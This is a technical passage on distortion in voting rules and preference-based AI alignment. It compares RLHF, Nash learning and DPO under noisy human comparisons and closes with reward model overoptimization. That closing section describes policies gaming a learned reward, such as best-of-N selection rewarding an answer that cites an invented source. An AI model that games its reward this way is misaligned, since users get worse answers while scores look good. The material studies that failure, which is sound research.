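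To see why this works, let c be the best option and divide the people into two groups. Those who prefer c to every committee member contribute at most n/√m to c's welfare, which is at most √m times the expected welfare of a random option. Everyone else likes some committee member at least as much as c, so they contribute at most the committee's total welfare, which is √m times the expected welfare of a random member. Adding the two parts gives a distortion of at most 2√m. The bound holds whenever no utility exceeds 1 and each person's utilities add up to at least 1, so it also covers people who give their favorite option 1 and their least favorite 0, and people who approve of some options and not others.

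The table shows the two orders of growth for three values of m. These leave out constant factors, so the table also gives the ranges that the arguments above establish with the constants included.

| Options m | m² | Best deterministic rule | √m | Best randomized rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 21 to 100 | 3.2 | 2 to 6 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2,451 to 10,000 | 10 | 6 to 20 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 25 million to 100 million | 100 | 51 to 200 |

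A loss factor of 25 million means that, for practical purposes, the rule guarantees nothing. For short lists, the constants matter a good deal. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, computed exact worst cases for a family of randomized rules with up to five options. These worst-case losses were well below the general upper bounds, and the best rule was not always the one those bounds favor.

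Their paper also explains that there is always a worst case in which each person values their top r options equally and the rest at zero, with r varying from person to person. In the example with ten options, r is 10 for X's supporters, 2 for the people who rank Z second, and 1 for everyone else.

Any utilities that add up to 1 are a weighted average of all-or-nothing patterns. For example, utilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are 30% "only the first counts", 40% "the first two count equally" and 30% "all three count equally". A rule's distortion exceeds some number d if the best option's welfare is more than d times the rule's welfare. The difference between these two quantities is linear in each person's utilities, so a mixture of patterns can't be worse than the worst pattern in it. The rankings therefore leave out how far down the list each person would still be satisfied. This can be anywhere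 from 1 to m, so rankings leave out more when the list is longer.

### Why the growth stops when utilities are distances

In many disagreements, people prefer options closer to their own position, as with political opinions or the right level of formality. The metric version of the theory treats people and options as points in a space, and each person ranks nearer options higher. The rule uses only the rankings, without access to the positions. Distortion is now the total distance from people to the chosen option, divided by the smallest such total for any available option.

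When a vote splits evenly, the chosen option's total distance from the voters can still be three times that of the best option. If A and B are one unit apart, with 50 people at A and 50 at the midpoint, the people at the midpoint are equally far from both and may report that they prefer B. The distances to A then total 25 and the distances to B total 75, but a rule that uses only the even split has no basis for choosing A over B. Adding more options doesn't make the worst case any worse, because Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved in 2020 that some deterministic rule has a distortion of exactly 3 for any number of options.

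They showed that there is always an option c for which one can assign each person v a partner u, using everyone as a partner once, such that v likes c at least as much as u's favorite. Let o be the best option and top(u) be u's favorite. Going from v to top(u) by way of o and u can't be shorter than going directly, so

d(v, c) ≤ d(v, top(u)) ≤ d(v, o) + d(o, u) + d(u, top(u)) ≤ d(v, o) + 2·d(u, o)

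The last step holds because u's favorite is at least as close to u as o is. Summing over everyone shows that the total distance to c is at most three times the total distance to o, and this bound doesn't depend on m, the number of options. A later rule, Plurality Veto, finds such an option with a simple procedure. Each option starts with one point for every person who ranks it first. People then take turns removing a point from their least favorite option that still has any, and the last option with points wins.

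The assumption about distances matters a lot here. Suppose a blind user needs a plain-text answer and can't use a picture at all, while a sighted user slightly prefers the picture. We might try to represent this by placing the blind user at distance 0 from the text and 100 from the picture, and the sighted user at 2 from the text and 1 from the picture. These distances are impossible in a metric space, because going from the blind user to the picture by way of the text and the sighted user takes only 0 + 2 + 1 = 3, and the direct distance can't be longer than that. A metric model can still set a mild preference against a strong one, as in the split vote above, but only if the person with the mild preference is far from both options. That person then adds a large distance to the total for either option, which limits the ratio between the totals. In the examples behind the m² and √m results,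 an indifferent person adds only 1/m to the welfare of any option, so the ratio can grow with m.

A factor of 3 in cost can also be a larger factor in utility. If utility is 1 minus cost, average costs of 0.3 and 0.9 correspond to utilities of 0.7 and 0.1, a factor of 7. Even under the distance assumption, the loss can grow with the number of options, m. Anshelevich and colleagues report that Ranked Pairs, a well-known method that builds a ranking from majority contests, has a metric distortion of order √m.

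Randomized rules can guarantee a bound below 3. The best known bound was 2.753 from 2024 until 2026, when researchers improved it several times. In August 2026, *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (Ye, 2026) lowered it to 5/2, and *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (2026) independently proves the same result. The rule uses a fair coin toss to choose between two lotteries. One is a maximal lottery, chosen so that a random person is at least as likely to prefer its pick to any other lottery's pick as the reverse. The other gives each option a probability proportional to its average score during a process like Plurality Veto.

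Ye's proof uses a share r of the people to measure how strongly the rankings conflict with the options' distances from the best option. The veto lottery's excess cost is at most r² in these units, which is small when few people's rankings conflict. The maximal lottery's excess cost is at most r and never more than 1/2, which is a tighter bound when many people's rankings conflict. The average of the two is at most 3r/4 for every r, which gives a distortion of at most 1 + 2 × 3/4 = 5/2.

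*Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) soon lowered the 5/2 bound with a different family of lotteries, and *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) lowered it further to 2.1248. No randomized rule can do better than about 2.1126, so the best achievable bound is nearly settled.

A side result in the paper by Cai and colleagues may be more useful for comparative feedback than the record. A rule that uses only the vote totals for each pair of options can't achieve a bound below 3, even with randomization. A rule that instead uses how often each option is the favorite in each group of three can achieve 7/3. Most preference data consist of pairs. Under the metric assumption, pairs are enough to keep the loss from growing with the number of options, but they leave some loss that data on groups of three could avoid.

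The loss depends heavily on which pairs people compare. Developers often test a new version of a model only against the current one and keep the winner. In *Stay or Switch?*, Fujii, Oh and Sakaue (2026) study this arrangement in the metric setting. If the majority decides each round, the distortion after T options is 2T − 1. In their example, half the people stand at 0 and half at 1, and the options arrive at 0, 2, −2, 4, −4 and so on. Each new option is as far from one half of the people as the current winner is. If that half votes for the new option and one extra voter breaks the deadlock between the halves, the new option wins every round. After ten options, the winner's total distance from the people is about 19 times that of the first option.

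Requiring a larger majority to replace the current winner slows the growth to order √T, which is the best a deterministic rule can do with these comparisons. Choosing at random keeps the distortion at 3, or at 5 if the new options can depend on earlier winners. A deterministic rule also achieves 3 if it uses everyone's full ranking of all the options so far and can return to an earlier option. The growth in this case comes from which comparisons are made, and it occurs even though everyone's utilities are well behaved.

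### When a few features describe the options

Ge and colleagues use a different restriction, with RLHF in mind. They describe each option by d non-negative features that add up to 1, and each person by d non-negative weights that also add up to 1. A person's utility for an option is the sum of each feature times its weight. A language model can produce so many responses that a bound that depends on m is of little use, but d might be small enough to give a useful one.

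For randomized rules with access to the features, the best distortion is of order √d, where d is the number of features, regardless of the number of options or people. With ten features and m = 10,000 options, √d is about 3, while √m is 100. For deterministic rules, the best distortion is between order d² and order d³. If the rule doesn't have access to the features, the paper's best guarantee is of order d.

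The deterministic rule behind the d³ bound keeps the option that has the most of each of the d features, which leaves at most d finalists, and then takes a plurality vote among them. Everyone puts a weight of at least 1/d on some feature. Ge and colleagues assume that the options are varied enough for each person's weights to be an average of the options' features. Some option therefore has at least 1/d of the feature that a person cares about most, and the finalist for that feature has at least as much. That finalist is worth at least 1/d² to the person. With n voters, the winner gets at least n/d votes from people who each value it at 1/d² or more, so its welfare is at least n/d³.

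Near-duplicates show why d is a better measure than m here. If a model learns another phrasing of an answer it could already give, m increases by one and the classical guarantees get weaker. In the linear model, the new phrasing has the same features as the old one, so adding it doesn't change what utilities people could have. The classical setting, with utilities that add up to 1, is the special case in which every option has its own feature and d equals m. In the linear model, the loss therefore grows with new options only to the extent that they bring new features.

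A developer still has to choose a rule that uses the structure. Plurality's distortion in the linear model is of order d times the smaller of m and n, because near-duplicate options split the vote. The size of d also matters, because language models represent text with thousands of numbers. For d = 4,000, the lower bound on distortion for deterministic rules is of order 16 million. The linear result is reassuring only if a small number of features accounts for what people want, and Ge and colleagues assume that structure without testing it.

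### Are these only worst cases?

The m² and √m results describe utilities chosen to make the rule perform as badly as possible, but people have no reason to arrange their preferences that way. Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023), in *Beyond the worst case*, instead draw each person's utility for each option independently from the same distribution. They define average distortion as the expected welfare of the best option divided by the expected welfare of the rule's choice. Picking an option at random never gives an average distortion above m.

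They prove that for some distributions no rule does much better than that. In their example, each utility is 1 with probability 1/(nm) and otherwise 0. With 100 options and 3,000 people, there are 300,000 combinations of person and option, and on average only one has a utility of 1. The chance that at least one does is about 63%. Someone who values an option ranks it first, but the other people are indifferent and rank everything at random. Each option gets around 30 first places by luck, so a single vote that reflects a real preference is hard to detect.

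Whatever the rule does, its expected welfare is at most 4/m, or 0.04 for 100 options. The best option's expected welfare is at least 0.63, so the average distortion is at least about 16, and it grows in proportion to m.

This example is still extreme, because almost everyone in it is indifferent to all the options, and it depends on making those people rank them anyway. If they could answer "no difference", only people who care would vote, and a rule could immediately find the valuable option. The example has some practical relevance, though, because many labelers have to choose a winner even when they see no real difference between two responses. Caragiannis and Fehrs also show that asking each person about the value of one option reduces the average distortion for such all-or-nothing utilities to a constant.

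If utilities are instead uniformly distributed between two non-negative numbers, the average distortion is at most 2 for any m. But picking an option at random already achieves this, because the expected utility of any option is at least half the maximum. With many people, the random differences between options also largely cancel out, so all the options have similar welfare. The distortion is therefore low because the choice of option has little effect on welfare, and it is almost no evidence of how well rankings identify the best option.

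Which rule performs best also depends on the assumption about utilities. Boutilier and colleagues prove that when utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, Borda gives the highest expected welfare of any rule. The expected utility of a person's kth choice is then (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1), which falls in equal steps, just as Borda points do. But Borda can lose all the available welfare when people care only about their favorites. Real utilities are unlikely to be independent, since nearly everyone dislikes a false answer, and such agreement makes it easier to choose a good option. The average-case results therefore don't predict the loss for an actual model, but they show that a large loss can occur without an adversary or a carefully arranged set of votes.

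### What has to change along with the number of options

How far the loss can grow with the number of options, m, depends on people's utilities. Suppose each person likes at least a share s of the options, gets the same utility from each of those, and gets nothing from the rest. A random option then satisfies each person with probability at least s, so picking at random loses at most a factor of 1/s. If everyone likes at least a tenth of the options, the loss is at most 10, whether there are a hundred options or a billion. The loss can grow without limit only if the share of options that some people like shrinks toward zero as m increases.

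The loss grows when the share shrinks, people want different things, and their rankings don't show differences in how much they would mind getting something else. A shrinking share alone isn't enough. Plurality finds the best option every time if everyone cares only about their favorite and the developer knows this. And if everyone wants the same rare option, they all rank it first, so there is no disagreement to resolve.

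The spread of utilities also limits the loss. If everyone's utility for every option is at least a fifth of the highest utility anyone has for any option, no choice can lose more than a factor of 5. The classical theorems have no such limit because they allow one person to get all their utility from an option that gives someone else none.

Adding new phrasings of a good answer probably leaves the share of satisfactory answers about the same. A model that learns a thousand specialized skills, each valuable to a small group and useless to everyone else, comes much closer to the conditions behind the √m bound. The loss in practice also depends on whether one choice has to serve everybody. If the model can identify a user's group from the request, it can give each group its own favorite, which removes the conflict between groups.

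## How random error in people's choices changes the result for RLHF

The classical losses of order m² and √m assume rankings without errors. When people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model instead, their errors carry some information about how much they care. Gölz and colleagues found that when many different people choose this way, a good method's worst-case welfare loss has a ceiling that depends on choice sharpness, β, and not on the number of options. RLHF can do much worse than that ceiling, depending on which outputs people compare.

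### Errors as a measure of intensity

Gölz and colleagues assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each of m options. A person's utilities don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the model covers more cases than the classical one. For each comparison, the developer draws a pair of options and a new person, who chooses between the two options according to the Bradley–Terry model. One answer per person isn't enough to sort people into groups with similar tastes. Gölz and colleagues measure distortion as the number of comparisons approaches infinity.

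In the earlier split vote, half the people are nearly indifferent between two responses, and the other half value the second at 1 and the first at 0. If everyone votes without error, the result is a tie. With random error (β = 5), the people who care pick the second response 99.3% of the time and the others pick it about half the time, so it wins about 75% of comparisons and the developer can see which response to choose.

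If the chance of winning rose linearly with the difference in utility, the win rate would depend only on the difference in average utility, and distortion would be 1. But the logistic curve flattens as the difference grows. At β = 5, a person picks the better option 92% of the time when the gap is 0.5 and 99% of the time when it is 1, so someone with twice as much at stake has only slightly more influence. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that with any curve other than a straight line, two populations can produce identical win rates and still differ in average utility.

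The argument also holds only if β is the same for everyone. At a utility gap of 0.2, a careful labeler with β = 10 picks the better option 88% of the time, while a hurried one with β = 2 picks it only 60% of the time. The careful labeler's preferences therefore count for more, even though both labelers care equally.

### From win rates to average utility

Gölz and colleagues handle the curve by bounding it between straight lines. Let u and v be one person's utilities for two options, x and y. The probability that this person picks x, minus ½, is an S-shaped function of u − v that passes through zero. The curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is T = β/4. A straight line from there to the curve at u − v = 1 has a smaller slope, C = 1/(1 + e^−β) − ½.

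When u is at least v, the curve lies below the steep line, so its height is at most T(u − v). That is at most Tu − Cv, because C is smaller than T. When u is less than v, the curve lies below the shallow line, so its height is at most C(u − v), which again is at most Tu − Cv. The same expression works in both cases, and because it is linear, averaging over all the people gives

P(x beats y) − ½ ≤ T · W(x) − C · W(y)

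where W is now average utility. A win rate therefore puts a limit on how much worse the winner can be.

Nash learning from human feedback is a training method that makes direct use of this. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time. (With no restriction on policies, this is the maximal lottery of voting theory.) Such a policy exists because the contest is a symmetric game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so neither player can have a built-in advantage. Let π be this policy and π* the permitted policy with the highest average utility. Since π wins at least half the time against π*, the left side of the inequality is at least zero, and rearranging gives

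W(π*) / W(π) ≤ T/C = (β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This ratio, R, is about 2.5 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10, whatever m is. The proof assumes little about the set of permitted policies, mainly that a mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted, so the bound holds for any KL cap and any reference policy. Gölz and colleagues suggest interpreting β through how often a person would pick their least favorite option over their favorite. If they would do so 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the loss is at most a factor of 2.34.

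### Why no method can do better

With one comparison per person, R is also the best guarantee that any method can give when there are many options. Suppose that β = 5, and that 2.5% of people value option X at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 97.5% value X at 0 and everything else at 0.01. X's supporters nearly always pick it, while its opponents pick against it only 51% of the time. With the exact shares, which are rounded here, these effects cancel and every option wins half its comparisons. The developer therefore can't tell which option is X, even though X has an average utility of about 0.025 and each of the others has about 0.01.

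The number of options matters here because a random pick is more likely to find X on a short list. For a fixed number of options m, the construction gives an unavoidable loss factor of Rm/(R + m − 1). At β = 5 that is 1.4 for two options, 2.2 for ten and 2.5 for a hundred, and it barely rises beyond that. Picking at random never loses more than a factor of m, so without a KL limit the best achievable worst-case loss factor is at most the smaller of R and m, and at least half of that.

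Adding options therefore does the most harm when judges are very reliable. With β = 1,000, R is 500, and going from ten options to a hundred raises the unavoidable loss from about 10 to more than 80. Random error puts a ceiling on the loss that doesn't depend on m, but this ceiling rises as judges make fewer errors.

If each person answers several questions, an elaborate method might find X from patterns within people's answers. Gölz and colleagues therefore prove the bound in that case only for methods that give a probability of at most 1/m to an option that loses to every other option by majority. These methods include both RLHF and Nash learning.

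### RLHF without a KL limit

RLHF fits one set of scores to everyone's choices. With no KL limit, it then puts all its probability on the option that wins the largest share of its comparisons against outputs drawn from μ, the distribution the developer used to choose outputs for comparison.

Gölz and colleagues bound the loss by using the inequality twice. The winning option beats a random opponent from μ at least half the time, so the average utility of a random opponent is at most R times the winner's. The best option's win share is no higher than the winner's, and applying the inequality to both shares gives a second factor of R. The loss is therefore at most R², which is of order β².

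In another example, RLHF loses a factor of order β. Suppose β = 5 and nearly every comparison includes option Y.

| Share of people | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Utility of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.0% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 95.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

X and Z each beat Y half the time, so a tiny increase in Z's utility makes Z the overall winner, even though X has about 3.5 times Z's average utility. The people in the first row like X a good deal, but this doesn't help X win because they like the option it is usually compared with even more.

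The next table compares the two methods when comparisons are unlimited. The figures for RLHF are lower and upper bounds on its worst-case loss.

| β | A person picks an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning (best possible for large m) | RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.11 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 3.5 to 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 8.0 to 25 |

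When judges often make mistakes even on large differences, the choice of method barely matters in the worst case. Chatbot Arena ranks models with the same kind of fit, so the same range applies to the gap between its top model and the model that would serve users best on average.

These figures assume that the reward model can give every option whatever score fits best, but real reward models score options through shared parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of known features. In its example, everyone prefers one option to a near-copy of it, but the fitted reward ranks the preferred option lower because it has slightly less of a feature that gets a positive weight from other comparisons. This can happen with the standard Bradley–Terry fit and with a broad family of alternatives, so the bounds for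 RLHF don't automatically carry over to a reward model with limited flexibility.

### How a KL limit can make the loss exponential

A KL limit can prevent RLHF from selecting the highest-scoring option, leaving only options whose scores may be in the wrong order. Gölz and colleagues give a three-option example that shows how bad this can get. In their example, at β = 10, about one person in 2,200 belongs to a minority with unusual tastes.

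| | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Utility of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.00045 | 0.9995 |

X is about 220 times as good as Y on average, and people comparing them directly pick X 73% of the time. But suppose Z is 10,000 times as common as X or Y among the outputs people compare. Nearly all the evidence about X and Y then comes from comparisons with Z, which almost always wins. Y beats Z about 5 times in 10,000, mostly because of the minority, while X beats Z about 3.5 times in 10,000. No single set of scores can match all three win rates, and the fit depends most on the most frequent comparisons, so Y gets a higher score than X.

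Without a KL limit the mistake is harmless, because Z has the highest score and is also the best option. But if the reference policy produces X and Y about half the time each and Z almost never, a KL cap of K = 0.69 is just enough to let a policy always produce X or always produce Y. The best permitted policy always produces X, while RLHF's policy always produces Y. In this example, RLHF loses a factor of about e^β/(10β), which is about 220 at β = 10 and 22,000 at β = 15. Nash learning loses at most a factor of 5 at β = 10, because it uses the win rate between X and Y directly.

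The loss is large only if the reference policy produces Z extremely rarely. Solving for the RLHF policy with these numbers gives a loss of about 1.5 if Z appears once in 10^10 outputs, 15 if it appears once in 10^50, and 140 if it appears once in 10^100. Any particular wording of a long answer can easily be that improbable, but here the combined probability of all versions of Z has to be that low.

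How developers pair outputs can also be a problem. The example draws the two outputs in each comparison independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that if the choice of one output can depend on the other, RLHF's loss is unbounded at every β, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee. They point out that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, so the outputs in each pair are not independent draws.

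### When people compare what the model actually produces

In the exponential example, Z dominates the comparisons but is almost absent from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparisons and the reference policy have the same distribution. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) answered this question and traced the exponential loss to the mismatch between the two. The paper studies a version of RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme scores before the policy is trained.

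Their bound uses a number B, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under μ and its probability under the reference policy. In what they describe as a representative regime for the strength of the KL penalty, the worst-case distortion is of order β · B, up to logarithmic factors. They prove this from both sides, so RLHF can't do much better than that in the worst case either. With no mismatch, the distortion is of order β, which is the best possible apart from a constant. (B is then zero, so the product β · B describes only cases with a real mismatch.)

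Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, restate the result for matching distributions and specify that it holds when β is at least 1, comparisons are unlimited, and both outputs in each pair are drawn independently from the reference policy. The result shows that RLHF's loss grows with β at the same rate as Nash learning's, but not that the factor is the same for both methods.

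Because B is a logarithm, it grows slowly. If an output is a thousand times as common in the comparisons as in the reference policy, its log ratio is 6.9, and if it is a million times as common, 13.8. The paper's plain-language summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. But extreme ratios may not be unusual for long texts, since the log ratio of a whole answer is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens (the words or word fragments that a model writes one at a time). If another model wrote the compared answers and gives each token 20% more probability on average than the reference policy does, a 500-token answer has a log ratio of about 90. At β = 5, β · B is about 450, before constants. This bound is far better than an exponential one when β is large, but it is still a weak guarantee.

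The two papers analyze slightly different algorithms, since the exponential example doesn't clip the rewards. So we can't conclude that matching the distributions solves the problem for every form of RLHF. The practical case for collecting fresh comparisons on the current model's outputs is still fairly clear, because doing so keeps B small and avoids the situation in which RLHF does worst.

### Where a larger repertoire comes back in

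None of these theorems describes a model that acquires new abilities, but their formulas suggest several ways a larger repertoire of behaviors would matter. What follows is inferred from those formulas, except where a source has shown it directly.

With a finite number of comparisons, the guarantees include an error term that depends on the rarest option. Let q be that option's share of the draws from μ and n the number of people, each of whom answers once. For Nash learning, the main part of the error is of order

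(1/β) · √( log(mn) / (n · q²) )

To keep this part of the error bound constant, the number of comparisons n has to grow roughly as 1/q², where q is the share of the rarest option. With m options, q is at most 1/m, so n has to be at least m², ignoring constants and logarithms. That is about a hundred comparisons for ten options and a million for a thousand. Adding one behavior that appears once in 10,000 outputs raises this to 100 million. For RLHF, another part of the error bound has an extra factor of m. These are upper bounds on the error, and a good reward model that generalizes from similar outputs may need far less data.

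Some of these extra comparisons are needed because of how the developer picks pairs. Brodkey and colleagues compare two ways of picking them for their own variant of Nash learning. If every pair is equally likely, the number of comparisons their guarantee requires grows with m(m − 1)/2, where m is the number of options. If one option comes from the policy in training and the other is a random alternative, the number grows only with m − 1. For a thousand options, the two factors are 499,500 and 999.

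New phrasings of an old answer add no new utilities, so they can't raise the ceiling R, but they do change which outputs are compared with each other. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a proof that the standard Bradley–Terry fit is sensitive to near-duplicates, and suggests that this could become a larger source of error as models produce more fluent paraphrases. Duplicates can replace the lopsided μ in the exponential example. Gölz and colleagues can instead include at least 4e^β copies of Z and make every output equally likely to appear in a comparison. That is about 600 copies at β = 5 and 88,000 at β = 10, and a model could easily write that many versions of one answer. A fit that gives less weight to outputs in crowded regions avoids the sensitivity, but someone has to decide which outputs count as close.

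Doubling the range of utilities has the same effect as doubling β, if people still detect a given difference in utility as reliably as before. If new abilities raise β from 5 to 10 in this way, the best possible worst-case loss doubles from 2.5 to 5.0, and the range for RLHF without a KL limit rises from 3.5–6.4 to 8–25.

The effect of a new option on distortion depends on whether it extends the top or the bottom of the utility range. Distortion is a ratio of utilities measured from the worst option, so adding a disastrous option raises the rescaled utility of every other option. If the old utilities ran from 0 to 1 and the new option is worth −1 to everyone, the old options lie between 0.5 and 1 after rescaling, and a policy that avoids the new option can't lose more than a factor of 2. The absolute loss may be as large as before. The pessimistic calculation fits much better when new options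 are very valuable to some people and useless to others.

How much people disagree about the best option probably matters more than m or the range. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, Nash learning's shortfall in average utility is at most (R − 1) · D. D is the average utility people would get if each received their own favorite, minus the average they get from the best single permitted policy. Suppose everyone's favorite is worth 1 to them and the best single permitted policy gives an average of 0.95. At β = 5 the shortfall is then at most 0.077, so the distortion is below 1.1 instead of 2.5. D stays small if a model learns a better answer that everyone likes, but it grows if the new answers each suit a different small group.

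The experiments suggest that typical losses are well below the worst case. The first used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated one comparison per person in the training data. With β = 4, Nash learning's distortion for the worst-off of six groups averaged 1.27. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. The corresponding figure was 1.32. The theoretical ceiling at β = 4 is 2.07, but it applies to the whole population, not to separate groups. Because the experiments had only four and six options, they can't show how the loss changes as the number of options grows.

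Finally, new behaviors can widen the mismatch between old comparisons and the current model. Adding options doesn't raise B if people compare each output about as often as the model produces it. But comparisons collected before a model gained an ability contain few examples of it and many answers the model no longer gives. The exponential example could describe such a model, with Z as the old style of answer and X and Y as two new behaviors that people have compared almost only with Z. If the comparisons contain no examples of a new behavior, none of these guarantees applies, because they all require every option to have some chance of appearing.

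## How far a learned reward can be optimized before it misleads

The guarantees for RLHF and Nash learning assume unlimited comparisons. Developers have a finite number, so their reward models make errors and can be overoptimized.

### How selection picks out errors

Best-of-N selection is the simplest way to optimize against a reward model. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the answer with the highest score. Suppose a policy can write these four answers:

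| Answer | True utility | Reward model's error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | +0.1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.4 | +0.9 | 1.3 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

The reward model's errors average zero. If the policy writes only answers A and B, B gets the highest score, 0.9, and its true utility of 0.8 is nearly as high as A's. If the policy also writes answer C, C wins with a score of 1.3, even though its true utility is only 0.4, because the reward model overrates it more than any other answer.

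A larger N still helps on average if the errors are well behaved, because an answer with a high score is usually better than average as well as overrated. Gao and colleagues work out the case in which utilities and errors are independent draws from bell curves. The top-scoring answer's lead over an average answer is then split between true utility and error in proportion to their variances. If both have a standard deviation of 1, half the lead is error. The best of ten answers leads by 2.2 in score and 1.1 in true utility, and the best of a thousand leads by 4.6 and 2.3.

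True utility can fall if some scoring errors are much larger than a bell curve would produce. Suppose one answer in a thousand cites an invented source, which earns it a score of 10 although its true utility is −3. The other answers are unchanged.

| Candidates N | Chance that at least one has the flaw | Winner's average score | Winner's average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
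| 10 | 1% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.0 | −1.1 |

A developer who reads 100 random answers has a 90% chance of seeing no example of the flaw. A very rare new behavior can therefore still do harm once the optimization is strong enough to find it.

### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in 2022. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project instead. In each pair of answers, the one this "gold" model scored higher counted as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

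They describe the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. For best-of-N selection the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for ten candidates, 5.9 for a thousand and 10 for 60,000. The gain in gold score followed two formulas:

best-of-N: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data with N up to 1,000, then used it to correctly predict the results for N up to 60,000.

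If the formulas continue to hold, best-of-N selection would do best at d = a/(2b) and lose its entire gain at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Reinforcement learning would lose its entire gain at e times its best distance, where the divergence is about 7.4 times as large.

Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to ordinary selection of noise, which removes a fixed share of the gain, as in the bell-curve example. They attribute the decline itself mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may give high scores to answers far longer than anyone wants.

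In reinforcement learning, the same value of the coefficient *a* fitted reward models of every size, while the coefficient *b* fell as the models grew. Larger reward models therefore gave roughly the same initial improvement but remained useful further from the reference policy.

More data also helped, but less predictably, and a and b didn't follow a clean pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, they all improved. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while using four times as many new comparisons improved it substantially. The small models were therefore limited more by a lack of information than by too few training steps.

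Reinforcement learning moved much further from the reference policy than best-of-N selection did to get the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against the reward model's own score, the two methods' curves looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, but they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

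The experiment leaves out human labeling mistakes, an important source of error. The gold model's scores define the true objective, so its labels are always correct. A person can pick an answer that only looks correct, and optimization against a model of that person's choices would then go wrong even if the model predicted every choice.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, each with seven strengths of KL regularization. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones.

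For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, although a parabola in d fitted them about equally well. Under weak regularization, most runs did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. In these methods, a developer can't add information from a comparison without also moving the policy.

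These methods still contain an implicit reward model. Up to a constant, its score for a response is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues show how loosely the comparisons may constrain that score. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the only data are that one judge prefers the first to the second and another prefers the second to the first. A policy that gives each of the first two responses half the time fits these data perfectly. So does a policy that almost always gives the third response, which nobody has judged, as long as the first two remain equally likely.

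A similar count applies to larger sets of options. If each of m responses could have any score, M comparisons would involve at most M differences between scores, so they would leave at least m − M directions in the space of scores unconstrained. Each new response that nobody compares adds another unconstrained direction. A neural network doesn't set every score separately, so in practice the scores of new responses depend on how it generalizes, which is not always reassuring. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, for example, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

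### A limit set by data and distance together

Gao and colleagues had no law for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues supply one by adding a KL cap to their bell-curve model of utilities (with mean μ and standard deviation σ). With M comparisons and a cap of K, the average gain in true utility satisfies

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is again the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so true gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). The proof treats the two quantities separately.

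The argument for K starts from the reference policy, which chooses without any information about utilities. The utility R of its response is therefore an ordinary draw from the bell curve, and for any positive number t the average of e^(t(R − μ)) is at most e^(t²σ²/2). A standard inequality limits how far an average can shift when a new policy replaces the reference. For any quantity f, the average of f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the reference. Setting f = t(R − μ) gives

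t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t makes the right side K/t + tσ²/2. The inequality holds for every t, so the tightest bound comes from the t that minimizes this expression. That is t = √(2K)/σ, which gives gain ≤ σ√(2K). This argument doesn't use comparisons, so the limit applies even to a developer who knows every utility exactly. Best-of-1,000 selection with perfect scores comes close, with a gain of 3.2σ against a limit of 3.4σ.

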